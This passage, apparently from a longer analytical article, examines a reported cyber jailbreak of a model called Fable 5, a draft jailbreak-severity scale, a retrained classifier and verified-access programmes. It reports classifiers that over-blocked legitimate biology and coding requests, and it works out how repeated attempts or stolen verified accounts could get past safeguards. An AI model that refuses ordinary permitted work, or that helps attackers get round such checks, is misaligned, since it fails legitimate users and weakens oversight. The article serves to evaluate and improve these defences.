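This dispute was harder to settle because the AI industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

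Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the new scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which ordinary software flaws to fix first. The new scale adds up scores on four criteria. The table applies these criteria to Amazon's report.

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None, according to Anthropic |
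| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | Several vulnerabilities, but Anthropic calls the technique narrow |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack | Disputed: Anthropic called it relatively simple, while CyberScoop describes manual work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could find or obtain it | Amazon found it within days but reported it privately |

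If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. The severity of Amazon's finding therefore depends almost entirely on whether weaker models could do the same.

Anthropic says other models could reproduce the results. In its tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code for the single exploit. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the report and reached a similar conclusion, calling the behaviour ordinary defensive work. Anthropic had given her the report, but the signatories of the open letter also said that other models could reproduce the results.

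This is fairly good evidence that the particular outputs in the report weren't new. It's weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because Anthropic reports that other models could find the vulnerabilities but doesn't say how often they succeeded. If a weaker model finds a flaw once in 50 attempts and Fable 5 finds it every time, the jailbreak still saves an attacker a lot of work.

The examples in a report also may not show the most a technique can do. To find out, testers would have to try it on vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to such models, but it hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to check.

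The government hasn't published evidence of a larger danger. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique, but Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion. If the suspicion was correct, the technique would score higher for discoverability, but under the draft scale this wouldn't matter if the capability gain was zero.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Measuring against existing tools makes sense for a single jailbreak, but the drawback across the industry is that once one company releases a dangerous ability without good safeguards, every other company's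 jailbreaks for the same ability are rated less severe.

The draft limits this problem by treating the calculated score as a minimum, which assessors can raise if, for example, there is no quick fix or a single output is dangerous enough by itself. The scale would be more credible if someone other than the affected developer assigned the scores. Anthropic proposed the scale after a dispute in which its position implies the lowest possible score, although Amazon's involvement in the drafting is reassuring.

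### The new classifier

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a set of trusted American organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after the suspension.

Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, saw the letter that ended the controls. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to inform it of malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement.

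In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, but Anthropic is the only source for this and for the classifier's results.

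The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks variations. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through at least once in 69 tries. But that many blocked attempts from one account should be easy to notice, which is one reason Anthropic requires all traffic to Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days.

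Anthropic says the new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but it hasn't said how much more often. If a service handles 10 million harmless coding requests a day, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the flag rate would add 10,000 false flags a day. If attackers used the technique 100 times a day and the classifier stopped every attempt, there would be 100 additional false flags for each attempt stopped.

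Moussouris had predicted a drawback like this during the suspension, when she argued that any fix would make the model less useful for defenders.

The value of the repair depends on whose assessment of the danger was correct. If the technique gave attackers nothing new, blocking it prevented almost no harm, and the main benefits were a restored safety margin and the model's return. If it could have given them more, the extra false flags may be justified. Anthropic's own description of the incident supports the first case, which is less favourable to its repair.

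To speed up future repairs, the company also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws, and began setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It promises to start temporary measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

### Relaxing the biology classifier

Anthropic corrected Fable 5's biology safeguards by loosening them. On 7 August, it announced that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

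Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then made new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. Users should now get Fable 5's own answer when they ask about lab results or symptoms, for example.

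The 85% reduction applies only to biology fallbacks, so it doesn't give the new rate per session or per query. If biology had caused 40% of all fallbacks, the total would have fallen by 34%. The figure also doesn't measure accuracy, because a classifier that ignored most biology requests would reduce fallbacks just as much. The check that the classifier still catches harmful requests is therefore essential, but Anthropic gives no recall figure for it. Part of the improvement was easy to achieve because the original classifier blocked nearly everything.

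By August, false flags also did less harm, because Fable 5 sent flagged biology requests to Claude Opus 5, a more capable model than Opus 4.8. A developer can reduce this harm without changing the classifier, as long as the better fallback model doesn't have the dangerous ability that the classifier is meant to block.

The strict biology safeguards lasted about two months, much longer than the hidden safeguard or the suspension. Anthropic argues that waiting for a better classifier before releasing Fable 5 would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months. That is probably true, but biologists got little benefit from the early release. Even after the update, dual-use questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered Fable 5's fallback, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

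### Access for verified professionals

Better classifiers can't fully solve this problem, because a penetration tester and a criminal may send the same request. Verified access, an access tier for vetted users, relies on information about the person instead.

The earlier rule for setting thresholds shows why this helps. If missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Suppose 1 in 500 requests (0.2%) for a type of exploit comes from a criminal. The developer should block them all, but if only 1 in 50,000 requests (0.002%) from verified professionals comes from a criminal, it should answer those.

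Anthropic has separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. It also again offered one model with two levels of safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 in September. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards are designed to allow work in those two fields, is available only through Anthropic's trusted access programmes. OpenAI has a similar scheme for biology, and acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers.

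These programmes leave out many legitimate users. OpenAI's is for selected institutions with service agreements with the company. Anthropic's life-sciences programme is for organisations, so a student or an independent researcher may not qualify. Verification for one model also doesn't guarantee access to the next. According to Anthropic's help page, the cybersecurity programme includes Opus 5 but not Opus 5.5.

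Some people with verified access may still misuse it. If 100,000 people have access and 1 in 50,000 has bad intentions, two people with bad intentions can use a less restricted model. That share could rise once a programme becomes well known, because criminals have good reason to join a verified organisation or take over an employee's account. Developers therefore still need to monitor verified users, even though monitoring may put off companies with confidential research.

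Anthropic also considers "account trust signals" when it adjusts the safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. This could help people who can't join a formal programme, but Anthropic's help page doesn't list the signals, so users can't tell what would make the company trust them more.

Even thorough vetting by the developer may not settle who gets access. When Mythos 5 returned in June, the government approved only American organisations, and Anthropic's foreign partners in Project Glasswing had to wait even though the company had already vetted them.
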